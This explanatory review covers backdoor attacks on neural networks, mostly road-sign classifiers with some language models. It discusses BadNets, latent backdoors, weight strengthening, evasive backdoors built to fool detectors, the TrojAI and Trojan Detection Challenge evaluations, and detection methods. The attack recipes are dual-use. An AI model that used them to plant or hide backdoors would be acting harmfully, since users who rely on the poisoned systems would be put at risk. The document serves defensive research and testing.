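Training leads the network to rule out the correct label on poisoned pictures because doing so lowers its loss. Each poisoned picture carries one of two wrong labels, chosen at random, so the network cannot predict which. If it gives each wrong label a probability of one half, its loss on every poisoned picture is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, its loss is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, which is about 0.4 higher.

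This attack reduced clean accuracy more than the single-target attack with the same trigger did. The average fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. Gu and colleagues call this only marginally lower, but a user who could compare it with the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor might disagree.

### Neurons that respond to the sticker

Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the random-target network, but its first layer lacked the dedicated trigger filters found in the digit networks. They suggest this is partly because the stickers, like the signs, appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small filter could match them all. The network may instead detect the stickers over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour.

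The evidence for such a detector is in the fifth and last convolutional layer. The researchers averaged each neuron's output over clean pictures and over pictures with the trigger, then plotted the difference. Three groups of neurons stood out. According to Gu and colleagues, these neurons fire if and only if the trigger is present, and the trigger does not affect any of the others.

Averages cannot fully support a claim that strong. Neurons in this layer never output a negative number, so one that averages zero over the clean pictures must have output zero for every one of them. But a high average over the triggered pictures doesn't show that the neuron fired on each of them. The plots also don't show how altering these neurons would affect the network's answers. The Swedish experiment, described below, gives better evidence on both points.

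### One photograph on a real street

The results so far all come from stickers added digitally to images. To test a real one, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

The 95% is the probability that the network assigned to its own answer on a single picture, not the attack's success rate. A network can be very confident and wrong, as this one was. Gu and colleagues report no other photographs, so the observed success rate is one out of one. Even if the note worked on only one photograph in twenty, a single trial would have a 5% chance of success.

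BadNets also omits two comparisons that would have taken almost no effort: the honest network's answer to the same photograph, and the backdoored network's answer to the same sign without the note. In principle, then, something else about the picture could have caused the mistake. This is unlikely, because in the repository's results the honest network classified fewer than 1.5% of stop signs with pasted stickers as speed-limit signs.

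The photograph is good evidence that a backdoor learned from squares pasted into images can respond to a real piece of paper. It might not have worked, because a real note has shadows and texture and turns with the sign. But the photograph is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed. Gu and colleagues say they took it to verify that their networks "reliably" misclassify stop signs, but a single picture can't verify that. They also call it the first real-world demonstration of a BadNet attack, which is reasonable if "real-world" refers to the sign and the note.

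The experiment used a still photograph, so it did not test how a moving car would respond. A car approaching a junction films the sign from many distances, and its software can combine the answers from many frames with other information, such as a map, before deciding whether to brake. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, calls the Post-it test "a single experiment" and counts it as one of only two earlier attempts to try backdoors with physical objects. Later researchers have taken many more photographs, mostly of faces.

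### From American to Swedish signs

In the last experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The Swedish dataset has five classes of sign, so the user enlarges the output layer from three neurons to five. She then retrains the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures and leaves the five convolutional layers unchanged. This was a common method of transfer learning, and it preserves the layers where Gu and colleagues had found the sticker-detecting neurons.

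For comparison, BadNets adapted an American network without the backdoor in the same way, then tested both Swedish networks on pictures with and without the trigger. The table shows the percentage of signs labelled correctly, and its last column gives the backdoored network's shortfall on signs with the trigger, in percentage points.

| Swedish signs | No trigger, honest | No trigger, backdoored | Trigger, honest | Trigger, backdoored | Shortfall with trigger |
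|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 9.5 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 46.7 | 3.8 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 40.9 | 9.9 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 44.2 | 12.7 |
| All signs | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 8.6 |

The backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, but its effect was much weaker. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored network was right 61.6% of the time, 8.6 points less often than the network without a backdoor. For the American network, the comparable gap was about 81 points. On clean signs, the backdoored Swedish network was slightly more accurate than the one without a backdoor, so the user would have no reason to reject it.

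The backdoored network did worse on triggered signs in all five classes, by 3.8 to 12.7 points. This consistency suggests that the 8.6-point gap is not just an accident of training, though the two networks also differ by 13.7 points on clean mandatory signs for no obvious reason. Gu and colleagues also confirmed that the neurons that had responded to the sticker on American signs responded to it on Swedish ones.

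The attacker could also no longer choose which label the network gave. The output layer that linked the sticker to particular labels was gone, and the new layers could not learn a similar link because the user's Swedish pictures contained no stickers. The only part of the backdoor left was a set of neurons that fired when a sticker appeared.

Gu and colleagues don't explain why those neurons cause mistakes, but the toy classifier, in which clean pictures had no effect on the sticker's weight, suggests a reason. If a neuron stays inactive on every clean Swedish sign, retraining barely adjusts the weights that lead from it into the new layers, so they stay near their random starting values. When a sticker appears, the neuron fires and feeds what amounts to noise into the rest of the network, which is sometimes enough to change the network's answer.

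### Strengthening the backdoor

If this explanation is right, louder neurons should cause more mistakes. Gu and colleagues tested this by what they call backdoor strengthening. Before publishing the American network, the attacker multiplies the weights and biases that feed the sticker-detecting neurons by a number $k$. Write $a$ for the inputs to such a neuron, $w$ for its weights and $b$ for its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to the weighted sum. The neuron outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for any positive $k$

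$$\max\big(0,\; k\,(w\cdot a + b)\big) = k\,\max\big(0,\; w\cdot a + b\big)$$

The neuron fires on the same inputs as before, but $k$ times as strongly. The researchers made versions of the American network with $k$ up to 100 and adapted each to Swedish signs. The last column below shows the honest network's 70.2% minus the accuracy on triggered signs.

| $k$ | No trigger | Trigger | Shortfall against the honest network |
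|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not strengthened) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 39.4 |

In the abstract, Gu and colleagues write that the backdoor can persist through retraining and "cause a drop in accuracy of 25% on average" when the trigger is present. In this table, that figure fits the network with $k = 20$, which falls $70.2 - 45.1 = 25.1$ points short of the honest network, and the body of the paper attaches the figure to that network. The ordinary attack, which a reader would naturally assume the abstract describes, gives a shortfall of $70.2 - 61.6 = 8.6$ points against the honest network, or a drop of $74.9 - 61.6 = 13.3$ points within the backdoored one. The abstract therefore describes an attacker who has edited the weights by hand, which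 someone who only contributes pictures cannot do.

Gu and colleagues report that this lowers accuracy on clean images by 3%, but the drop in their table is slightly larger. At $k = 20$ the network scores 68.3% on clean signs, 4.4 points below the honestly trained network and 6.6 below the unstrengthened backdoored one. An attacker might prefer $k = 10$, which gives most of the effect and leaves clean accuracy only 1.4 points below that of the honestly trained network. Raising $k$ beyond 50 gains little, because clean and triggered accuracy fall together and the gap between them stays at about 28 points.

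The loss of clean accuracy is also evidence against the claim that these neurons fire only when the trigger is present. If their activations had been zero on every clean Swedish sign, multiplying them by $k$ would have made no difference to clean signs, in training or in testing. But clean accuracy fell with each increase in $k$, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so at least some of the neurons must also respond to something on clean Swedish signs. The experiment still confirms that the neurons contribute to the backdoor, since amplifying them made the network much less accurate on triggered signs.

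Yao found the backdoor even harder to isolate in a network trained on German signs. He switched off neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those least active on clean pictures, where the backdoor would be expected to be. After he had switched off 78.1% of them, clean accuracy had fallen to 60.4%, but the attack still succeeded more than 82.3% of the time. He concluded that the neurons used for the backdoor and those used for the normal task may not be cleanly separable, especially in the deeper layers.

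Gu and colleagues made a good score on the original task one condition for the transfer attack, but they do not report how the strengthened networks performed on American signs.

### Backdoors built to survive retraining

The backdoor in the Swedish attack was not designed for transfer. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed one that was, which they call a latent backdoor, in *Regula Sub-rosa*. They observed that an ordinary backdoor connects a trigger to an output label, and that transfer learning discards the output layer. Yao later wrote that transfer learning completely disrupts ordinary backdoors, and that experiments had confirmed this. That claim may be compatible with the Swedish result, because Gu and colleagues counted every additional mistake as a success, whereas Yao was interested in attacks that produce a label the attacker chose.

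A latent backdoor connects the trigger to the network's internal features instead. Suppose an attacker plans to publish a network for German signs, expecting somebody to adapt it to American ones. He picks a target class the German network doesn't have, such as the American stop sign, and collects photographs of it. He temporarily retrains the network, adding the stop sign as a class. He then chooses a layer $K$ that he expects users to leave unchanged, and computes a coloured pattern that makes any picture produce features at that layer similar to those of a stop sign.

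Next he adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the match closer. For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, he minimises

$$J_\theta = \ell\big(y,\, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\Big(F_\theta^{K}\big(A(x)\big),\, \phi\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, $A(x)$ is the picture with the trigger pasted in, $F_\theta^K$ gives the features at layer $K$, and $\phi$ is the typical features of a real stop sign at that layer. $D$ measures the difference between the triggered picture's features and $\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference.

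Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the stop sign from the list of labels, and publishes the network with advice on which layers to keep frozen. The backdoor has no visible effect yet, because the network cannot output that label. The user unknowingly completes the backdoor when she adds American stop signs as a class and trains the last layers to recognise their features. Any picture with the trigger has nearly the same features at layer $K$, so the later layers also classify it as a stop sign, however she has trained them.

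Yao and colleagues tested this with an eight-layer network that classified 43 kinds of German sign. They adapted it to 17 kinds of American sign by retraining the last two layers. The attacker had 50 pictures of the target sign. The adapted network gave the target label to every test picture with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a network adapted from an original without the backdoor. In a more realistic version, the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the user's, because the researchers photographed stop signs on the street with smartphones. The attack again succeeded 100% of the time with 16 photographs, and its success rate averaged 67.1% with only one.

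These numbers are far better for the attacker than the Swedish ones, and he also gets to choose the label. But he loses the ease of the Post-it attack, because the trigger in a latent backdoor has to be a computed pattern. Random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time, and Yao reports that plain white, yellow or blue squares stayed below 5.5%, so an ordinary yellow Post-it would be nearly useless.

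The tests were also easier in some ways than the one on the American roads. Both networks were classifiers, so they did not have to find the sign first. In the smartphone version, which Yao and colleagues call a real-world attack, only the photographs used to build the backdoor came from the street. The triggers were digital, an assumption Yao calls unrealistic in his thesis.

A latent backdoor also depends on the user freezing the layers the attacker expects. In a 16-layer face-recognition network with the trigger tied to the fourteenth layer, the attack success rate fell to 0% when the user retrained any earlier layer. The user cannot know which layer the attacker chose, so retraining every layer is safest. But people usually use transfer learning because they have few pictures of their own, and when Yao and colleagues retrained more layers on the same small set, clean accuracy fell.

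## Why plant a backdoor on purpose to test a system?

Ordinary testing is unlikely to show whether a downloaded network has a backdoor, because the backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger is a yellow note on a sign, and one street photograph in 10,000 happens to show one. The probability that $n$ independent photographs all lack the note is $(1-0.0001)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

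$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

The user needs about 30,000 photographs. The usual collection of German road signs has 12,630 test pictures, which would give her a 72% chance.

She would probably not notice the note even if it turned up, because a network with 90% clean accuracy makes about 3,000 mistakes on 30,000 pictures, and the backdoor would add only about three more. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by chance, so that no number of ordinary pictures would reveal the backdoor. Pasting on every possible pattern is impractical too, because a colour patch of only 3 by 3 pixels can take $256^{27}$ forms, or about $10^{65}$, before we count the places where it could go.

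A tester who plants the backdoors herself knows which networks have them. Suppose she gives an inspector 100 networks, 50 of them with backdoors, and he flags 40 of those 50 and five of the clean ones. He has caught 80% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean networks. If she had given him 100 networks of unknown origin, she would know how many he flagged but not how many backdoors he missed.

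Engineers call this fault injection. They cut the power to a server to check that the backup takes over, or flip bits in a computer's memory to see whether the software recovers. Software testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 real ones, they seem to catch about three-quarters of all bugs. The program then had about 40 real bugs, and about ten remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted bugs are about as hard to find as the real ones. That is harder to arrange with backdoors, because an attacker can look for the kind of fault that the inspection misses.

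The number of planted backdoors also matters. An inspection that catches all 20 planted backdoors may still miss up to 14% of similar ones, since one that catches 86% of them has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) proposed stress-testing backdoor detectors through a competition in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors, each side adapting to the other. In a separate discussion of abilities that a model's designers don't know about, they suggested implanting hidden functions to check that detection methods are sensitive enough to find known flaws. They expected this to help researchers improve the methods too. Implanting measures how well a method finds faults that the tester thought of, and a competition also gives some idea of how well the method works against people trying to evade it.

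### Testing the data, the acceptance check and the detector

Planted backdoors can test the data pipeline, the procedure for accepting a finished model, or a particular detector. All of these tests need clean networks for comparison, trained in the same way as the backdoored ones. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes the ideal control as a twin trained with the same settings and random seed, but with the unmodified original in place of each poisoned picture. Without such a control, a detector may score well by recognising some other difference between the two groups' training.

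To test the data pipeline, the tester adds poisoned pictures where a real attacker could, for instance in a batch from an outside labelling firm. The people who check the data don't know which pictures she has altered. She counts how many poisoned pictures and how many clean ones the checks remove, then trains a network on the rest to see whether the backdoor still works. She needs to train the network because even a few remaining poisoned pictures can create a backdoor. In the face-recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, about 50 among 600,000 were enough, so a filter that removed 90% of 500 poisoned pictures might still fail. The tester also has to keep a list of her pictures so that she can delete them before anyone trains the real product.

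To test the acceptance procedure, the tester submits finished networks, some clean and some backdoored, to the people who normally approve models. The tester presents the networks in random order without saying how many have backdoors, then counts the backdoored networks the reviewers accept and the clean ones they reject. The BadNets road-sign results show why both counts are needed. Requiring 85% accuracy in every class would have rejected all three backdoored networks in the published table, but also the clean network in the repository's results.

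Testers should try a detector on many networks, because running a thousand pictures through one backdoored network still tests it against only one backdoor. They should withhold whole families of triggers from the detector's designers. Otherwise a detector that only recognises coloured squares may look more general than it is. The designers should hand over a finished program that runs without their help on networks they have never seen. An adaptive attacker then gets a copy of the detector and tries to build a backdoor that passes it, while keeping both clean accuracy and the attack success rate high.

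The tester should also report the false-alarm rate, since backdoors are probably much rarer in practice than in tests. For example, if a detector catches 90% of backdoored networks and raises false alarms on 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten alarms are correct when half the networks have backdoors. Fewer than one in a hundred are correct when only one network in a thousand has a backdoor.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

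*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that Hendrycks and other researchers ran in 2022, of the kind he and his colleagues had called for. For the main task, the organisers trained 3,000 networks on handwritten digits, German road signs and two collections of small photographs, and put backdoors in half of them. Some triggers were patches of random black and white pixels, with a different size and position for each network. Others were random noise blended over the whole picture. The organisers made these backdoors harder to find than usual by starting from clean networks and penalising changes that made a network look unlike a clean one.

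Participants received some networks labelled as clean or backdoored, and had to give each remaining network a suspicion score. The organisers measured success by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In two further tasks, participants knew that the networks had backdoors and had to name the target label in one task and locate the trigger in the other.

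| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find backdoored networks | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target label | accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round, harder backdoors | AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The backdoors for the final round came from the evasive track, where participants acted as attackers. Each team had to submit 200 digit-recognising networks with specified triggers and target labels, each with an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors on these networks and scored the team by the highest AUC any detector achieved. Standard backdoors scored 0.941 and the organisers' own evasive ones 0.739. The best entry lowered the score to 0.493.

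The scoring had a flaw that exaggerated this success. Teams could improve their score by pushing a detector's AUC far below 0.5, but this made their networks easy to recognise by reversing the detector's verdicts. An AUC of 0.2, for example, becomes 0.8 when the verdicts are reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' backdoors after allowing for this.

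For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to build 1,000 new digit networks, half of them with backdoors. Three well-known detectors did poorly on them, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams' detectors rated every backdoored network as more suspicious than every clean one. A backdoor that gets past existing detectors can be easy to find with a new one. The attackers had no chance to respond to the winning detectors, so we can't tell from this result whether those detectors would withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

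The winning detectors examined the networks' weights directly. One team computed simple summary statistics for each layer and trained a small model on them. Such a detector may have partly detected how the organisers inserted the backdoors. They started from clean networks and trained them further, and Mazeika and colleagues don't describe giving the clean networks in the comparison any matching extra training. If there was none, signs of retraining would have been enough to tell the two groups apart. Clean networks given the same extra training would have shown whether the detector relied on those signs.

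Seventy teams submitted entries, and the 2022 figures are the competition's final scores. These scores are strong evidence that backdoored networks can be separated from clean ones when labelled examples of the same attacks are available, but a buyer with one suspicious network usually has no such examples.

### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a much larger series of tests from 2020 in its TrojAI programme. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The programme's evaluators, led by NIST, built 19,264 networks for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. They assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and wants to check it before use.

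The first rounds resembled the BadNets experiment. The evaluators placed a traffic sign on a photograph of a street and used a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, only in one part of the picture or only in a particular colour. To train a network to respond to a trigger on only one class of sign, the evaluators often put the same polygon on signs from other classes and left their labels correct, so that the polygon alone did not predict a wrong label. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole image, like a photo filter.

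Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on withheld networks, using machines with no internet connection. The teams could not look at those networks or adjust a detector while it was running. But they could submit again about every 12 hours and might have learned about the test set from their scores, so NIST kept another set of networks in reserve to check for this. NIST also released fewer training examples over the years, going from 1,000 in the first round to one clean network and one backdoored network in some later rounds.

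The table gives the best AUC in selected rounds among three teams that used trigger inversion, a search for a pattern that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

| Round | Networks in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
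| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores don't improve steadily, but the evaluators meant the rounds to get harder, so the detectors may still have improved. The perfect score in the last row comes from 12 networks and depended on strong backdoors. When the evaluators tried that round's four best detectors on language models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

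An AUC doesn't show how many alarms are false, and the programme had persistent trouble with false alarms. If a clean network often mistakes one sign for another, a detector may wrongly flag it as backdoored. Adversarial examples cause similar confusion, because a computed patch can make a clean network misclassify a sign much as a trigger does in a backdoored one. The evaluators therefore tried to make all their networks accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. This made the test fairer, but the same detector could raise more false alarms on a buyer's networks if they are less carefully made.

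How the evaluators made the backdoored networks also affected the results. When they planted backdoors by retraining a public model, the weights moved only slightly, and anyone with the original could look for odd changes. Training every network from scratch removed this clue because each one ended up with very different weights. The evaluators did this wherever practical, but had to retrain existing models for the object-detection and language rounds.

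Detectors that did well in one round often did poorly in the next. One team did well on the image classifiers of December 2020 but poorly on those of August 2020 and February 2021, although the task was the same. Another team's early entries did very well on the networks it had trained on but poorly on the withheld ones, though its later entries narrowed the gap. In the round the evaluators studied most closely, teams did not score much better on the test set than on the reserve set, so there was little sign that they had exploited repeated submissions.

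At first the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores about 0.69. In August 2020 one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times as high as if it had answered 50% every time. Teams learned to avoid such scores by not reporting probabilities close to 0 or 1, which improved their cross-entropy without finding any more backdoors. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

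In its last year, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It scored each method by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it eliminated by the share of clean accuracy it preserved. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The best method described for image classifiers scored above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning of weights. On language models, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

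### BackdoorBench

TrojAI's teams worked blind on networks that someone else had made. A benchmark instead runs many published attacks and defences under the same conditions. The largest for image classifiers is *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which includes 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The main comparison covers 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences, on four image datasets and four network designs, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

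Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, Wu and colleagues measure how often the network correctly labels pictures with the trigger after the defence. This is a stricter test of a repair than attack success rate. If a network used to read a stop sign with a yellow note as "speed limit" and now reads it as "warning sign", its attack success rate has fallen, but it is no safer to drive with. Recovering the correct label was harder in datasets with more classes.

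Wu and colleagues also combine two of the measures into a single rating. If $\Delta_{ASR}$ is the fall in attack success rate after the defence and $\Delta_{Acc}$ the fall in clean accuracy, the defence effectiveness rating is

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta_{Acc}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores $(0.90 - 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94$. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than no defence.

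Most defences easily removed the BadNets backdoor. The blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, also from 2017, was still hard to remove on all four datasets. Many defences did much worse on the dataset with the most classes, which has 200 kinds of object. A researcher who tests a new defence only on BadNets and small, simple pictures will therefore probably overrate it. *SoK* (2025), a review of how 183 papers tested backdoor defences, found that the tests often used old attacks, easy datasets and weak attackers, and that published results may substantially overstate how well defences work.

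Poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove. For several defences, a higher poisoning rate did make removal harder. But with defences that retrain the network on a small set of clean pictures, the attack success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In one attack that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, the network poisoned at a rate of 5% already classified 99% of the clean retraining pictures correctly, so retraining barely changed its weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and the larger weight changes that followed also disrupted the backdoor. A test at 10% alone would not have shown that an attacker could do better against this defence by using less poison.

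Some of BackdoorBench's published figures for the accuracy lost to defences are misleading for a different reason, which Xu and colleagues discovered in October 2026. Training programs usually reduce the step size as training goes on, which improves the final accuracy. For three of the 16 attacks they examined, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction for the hundredth pass through the data, but training stopped after 100 passes. The reduction never took effect, so these networks were unusually inaccurate before any defence was applied. Defences that retrain a network then seemed to remove the backdoor and improve clean accuracy at the same time.

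To find the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules between BadNets and one of the affected attacks, WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture. They then applied three retraining defences to twins without a working backdoor. The benchmark's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they left at most ten poisoned pictures in each training set of 50,000 and checked that the trigger did not work. The last column below is the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

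| Training recipe | Step size | Clean accuracy before defence | Change after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as published | constant | 91.50 | +1.84 |
| WaNet, corrected | reduced | 94.18 | −0.78 |
| BadNets, as published | reduced | 93.71 | −0.50 |
| BadNets, altered | constant | 91.09 | +2.08 |

The gain in clean accuracy varies with the training schedule, not the attack. These networks had no working backdoor to remove, so the gain must come from the extra training. The problem doesn't show up in the DER score because the formula counts any improvement in clean accuracy as zero loss. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers on defences that cite the benchmark and found two whose claim of no accuracy loss depends on the affected results.

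The error does not change the ranking of defences against any single attack, because the defences all start from the same network. It does affect comparisons between attacks, and any claim that a defence does no harm. Xu and colleagues also tested eight defences on a twin of the BadNets network. Seven lowered its clean accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. A user who applies one of these defences as a precaution loses accuracy even if her network never had a backdoor.

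## How are backdoors found or removed, and when does that fail?

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training pictures, in the finished network, or in each new picture the network receives in use. If she trained the network herself, she still has the training pictures, but if she downloaded it, she usually has only the weights and some clean pictures of her own. Every method assumes that a backdoor differs from normal behaviour in a particular way, and attackers have usually succeeded by building backdoors that don't differ in that way.

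Researchers first tested most of these methods on small opaque patches like the ones in BadNets, often with excellent results. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many of the older methods still work when the attacker puts the same patch on every picture. They do worse against triggers computed separately for each picture, backdoors written directly into the weights, and backdoors that a network inherits from a pre-trained one.

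### Outliers in the training data

When an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", the image is hard to distinguish from real speed-limit signs in the training set by its pixels, because ordinary pictures of one class vary so much. It may stand out inside the trained network, which has learned to respond strongly to the sticker. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this difference to filter out poisoned training images.

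The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, she feeds in all the pictures $x_i$ that have it and records their features $R(x_i)$, the outputs of a late layer. She subtracts the average $\bar R$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the remaining differences are largest, known as the top singular vector. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

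If she believes that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pictures are poisoned, she removes the fraction $1.5\,\varepsilon$ with the highest scores. She does this for every label, since she doesn't know which one the attacker chose, and then trains a new network on the remaining pictures.

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average features of the clean and poisoned pictures, and suppose that neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The scores then separate the groups almost completely if

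$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart when 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and about $35\sigma$ apart when 0.5% are. The guarantee is therefore weakest against an attacker who needs to poison only a few pictures, though the filter may also work at smaller distances.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes, and the attacks succeeded on 74% to 99.9% of test pictures. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. In the worst run, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Removing 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 7.5% of the data, left accuracy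 on clean pictures at 92–93%.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the same gap by sorting the training pictures into groups. They record the last hidden layer's output for each picture and compress it to ten numbers. They then use k-means, a clustering algorithm, to split each label's pictures into two clusters. If an attacker has poisoned the label, one cluster should hold the poisoned pictures.

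K-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean, so the defender needs another check. The most reliable one was to train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the pictures in that cluster. Suppose the cluster has 100 pictures labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 90 as "stop" and five as "speed limit". Dividing the number of pictures that keep their label by the number in the most common other class gives $5/90$, or about 0.06. The researchers treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning.

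They tested this on American road signs cropped from video, pasting a Post-it-like image onto stop signs and relabelling them "speed limit". The method found every poisoned picture with no false alarms when poisoned pictures made up 15% or 33% of a class. They could not get the backdoor to work at 10% or less, so the road-sign test covers only heavy poisoning. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of pictures correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

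Both methods fail if the network represents poisoned pictures much as it does clean ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues thought this would be hard to achieve for an attacker who only supplies pictures. Training on the disguised pictures might not give the network a usable backdoor, and the attacker would probably have to add computed changes to his test pictures too, so he could no longer simply use a Post-it note.

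*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) is evidence against that view. It tests the clean-label attack in which training pictures imitate the features of triggered ones without showing the trigger. The researchers made detection easier by applying the spectral filter only to the poisoned class, which had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned ones, and in the best case it caught about half. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17, so in most cases the poisoned pictures were not outliers. However, the attacker needs a network whose features are similar to the victim's.

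Correct labels should also defeat the retraining check in activation clustering. If the poisoned pictures really show speed-limit signs, a new network will label most of them "speed limit", and the check will wrongly pass the cluster as clean.

Faint triggers may be another problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned features do not separate well. But Tran and colleagues filtered out single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so the result may depend on the attack's details or on how the defender measures separation.

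Spectral filtering is still in use. In federated learning, many participants train one model without pooling their data, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral filtering to pick out suspicious pictures on each participant's computer. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

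### Searching the network for a patch

A user who downloaded a network has no training set to filter, so *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for the trigger instead. If a 16-pixel sticker makes the network label every sign "speed limit", changing 16 pixels is enough to get that label for any picture. If there is no backdoor for "yield", getting that label for every picture should take a much larger patch.

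For each label $y_t$, the method looks for the smallest patch that sends every picture there. A patch consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the patch replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was:

$$A(x) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The search starts from a set of clean pictures $X$ and minimises

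$$\sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x))\big) + \lambda\,\lvert m\rvert$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss and $\lvert m\rvert$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

They then check whether any label's patch is abnormally small. Let $s_i$ be the patch size for label $i$ and $\tilde s$ the median size. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the distances $\lvert s_j-\tilde s\rvert$. The anomaly index is

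$$a_i = \frac{\lvert s_i-\tilde s\rvert}{1.4826\times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

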